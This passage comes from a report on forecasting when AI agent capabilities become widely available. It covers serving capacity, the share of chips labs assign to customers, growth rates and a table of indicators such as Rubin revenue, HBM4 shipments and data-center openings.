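A forecast should give separate dates for when a lab first has a capability and when many people can use it. The first date depends on the lab's training cluster, its research and the length of the training run. The second depends on serving capacity, prices, safeguards and government rules.

To forecast wide use, the forecaster first has to define it, for example as 10 million agents running at once at a price most companies would pay. The forecast date is the first month in which S(t) reaches that level. In the earlier example, the lab could serve 4.0 million agents at the end of June. If its capacity grew 4.6-fold a year, as Li found for the world's agentic capacity, it would reach 10 million about seven months later. If the number of agents needed had doubled to 20 million by then, the lab would reach the new level almost 13 months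 after the end of June.

Demand may grow faster than capacity for much longer than that. Epoch AI expected a shortage to raise the price of large models while everyday users moved to smaller, cheaper ones, which it expected to match the current frontier quickly. A forecast about a level of ability should therefore allow for smaller models reaching that level, which a forecast about a particular large model need not do.

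The share of chips assigned to users can matter more than the installation lag. Dean expected the leading lab to use only about 20% of its computing power for outside customers by the end of 2027, with most of the rest going to research and training. If a lab cut that share from 50% to 20%, its serving capacity would fall by 60%, the same reduction that a 12-month lag causes when computing power grows 2.5-fold a year.

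The right measure of output also depends on which date the forecast is for. Dean generally measured chips by arithmetic speed but used memory bandwidth to estimate how many research agents a lab could run. That was sensible, because agentic capacity has grown much faster than arithmetic speed, so a forecast based on arithmetic speed alone would put the date of wide use too late.

### Indicators to watch

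New evidence usually affects one term of the formula, so a forecaster can update that term and leave the others alone.

| Indicator | Term | What would change the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin revenue in the quarter ending January 2027 | D | Below about $28 billion, Rubin has probably not reached volume, so its ramp should move back a quarter |
| HBM4 shipments and customer qualification | D | Continued shortages would cut Rubin's output for several more quarters |
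| Epoch AI's quarterly chip sales | D | Faster growth once Rubin sales are included would suggest that the recent slowdown was a lull |
| Time from Nvidia's sale to a customer's first use | F | Each extra month lowers working capacity by about 7% |
| Opening dates of large data centers | P | Widespread slips alongside rising chip inventories would mean that power has become the tighter limit |
| AgentX and AgentPerf results for Rubin | q | A large gain at the speed users need would raise serving capacity even if deliveries were unchanged |
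| Labs' spending on research and on customers | u | A shift towards research would delay wide use but might bring new capabilities sooner |
| Usage limits and token prices | S compared with demand | Looser limits or lower prices would suggest that capacity is catching up |

Orders for wafers and memory give about half a year's advance notice, and new wafer factories give two years or more. Usage limits reflect only current conditions.

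Epoch AI's *AI data centers* provides two more early signals. Computing capacity at the largest single site has doubled about every seven months, or roughly 3.3-fold a year. If that growth slowed while total deliveries kept growing, it would limit the largest training runs before it affected most users, because many smaller sites can still serve customers. Epoch AI also projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. These companies can borrow to keep building, but if lenders became cautious, orders would fall long before the number of running chips did.

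Nvidia can record revenue before a rack is finished, so if chip sales rise while server makers grow more slowly, that would be a warning that F is getting worse.
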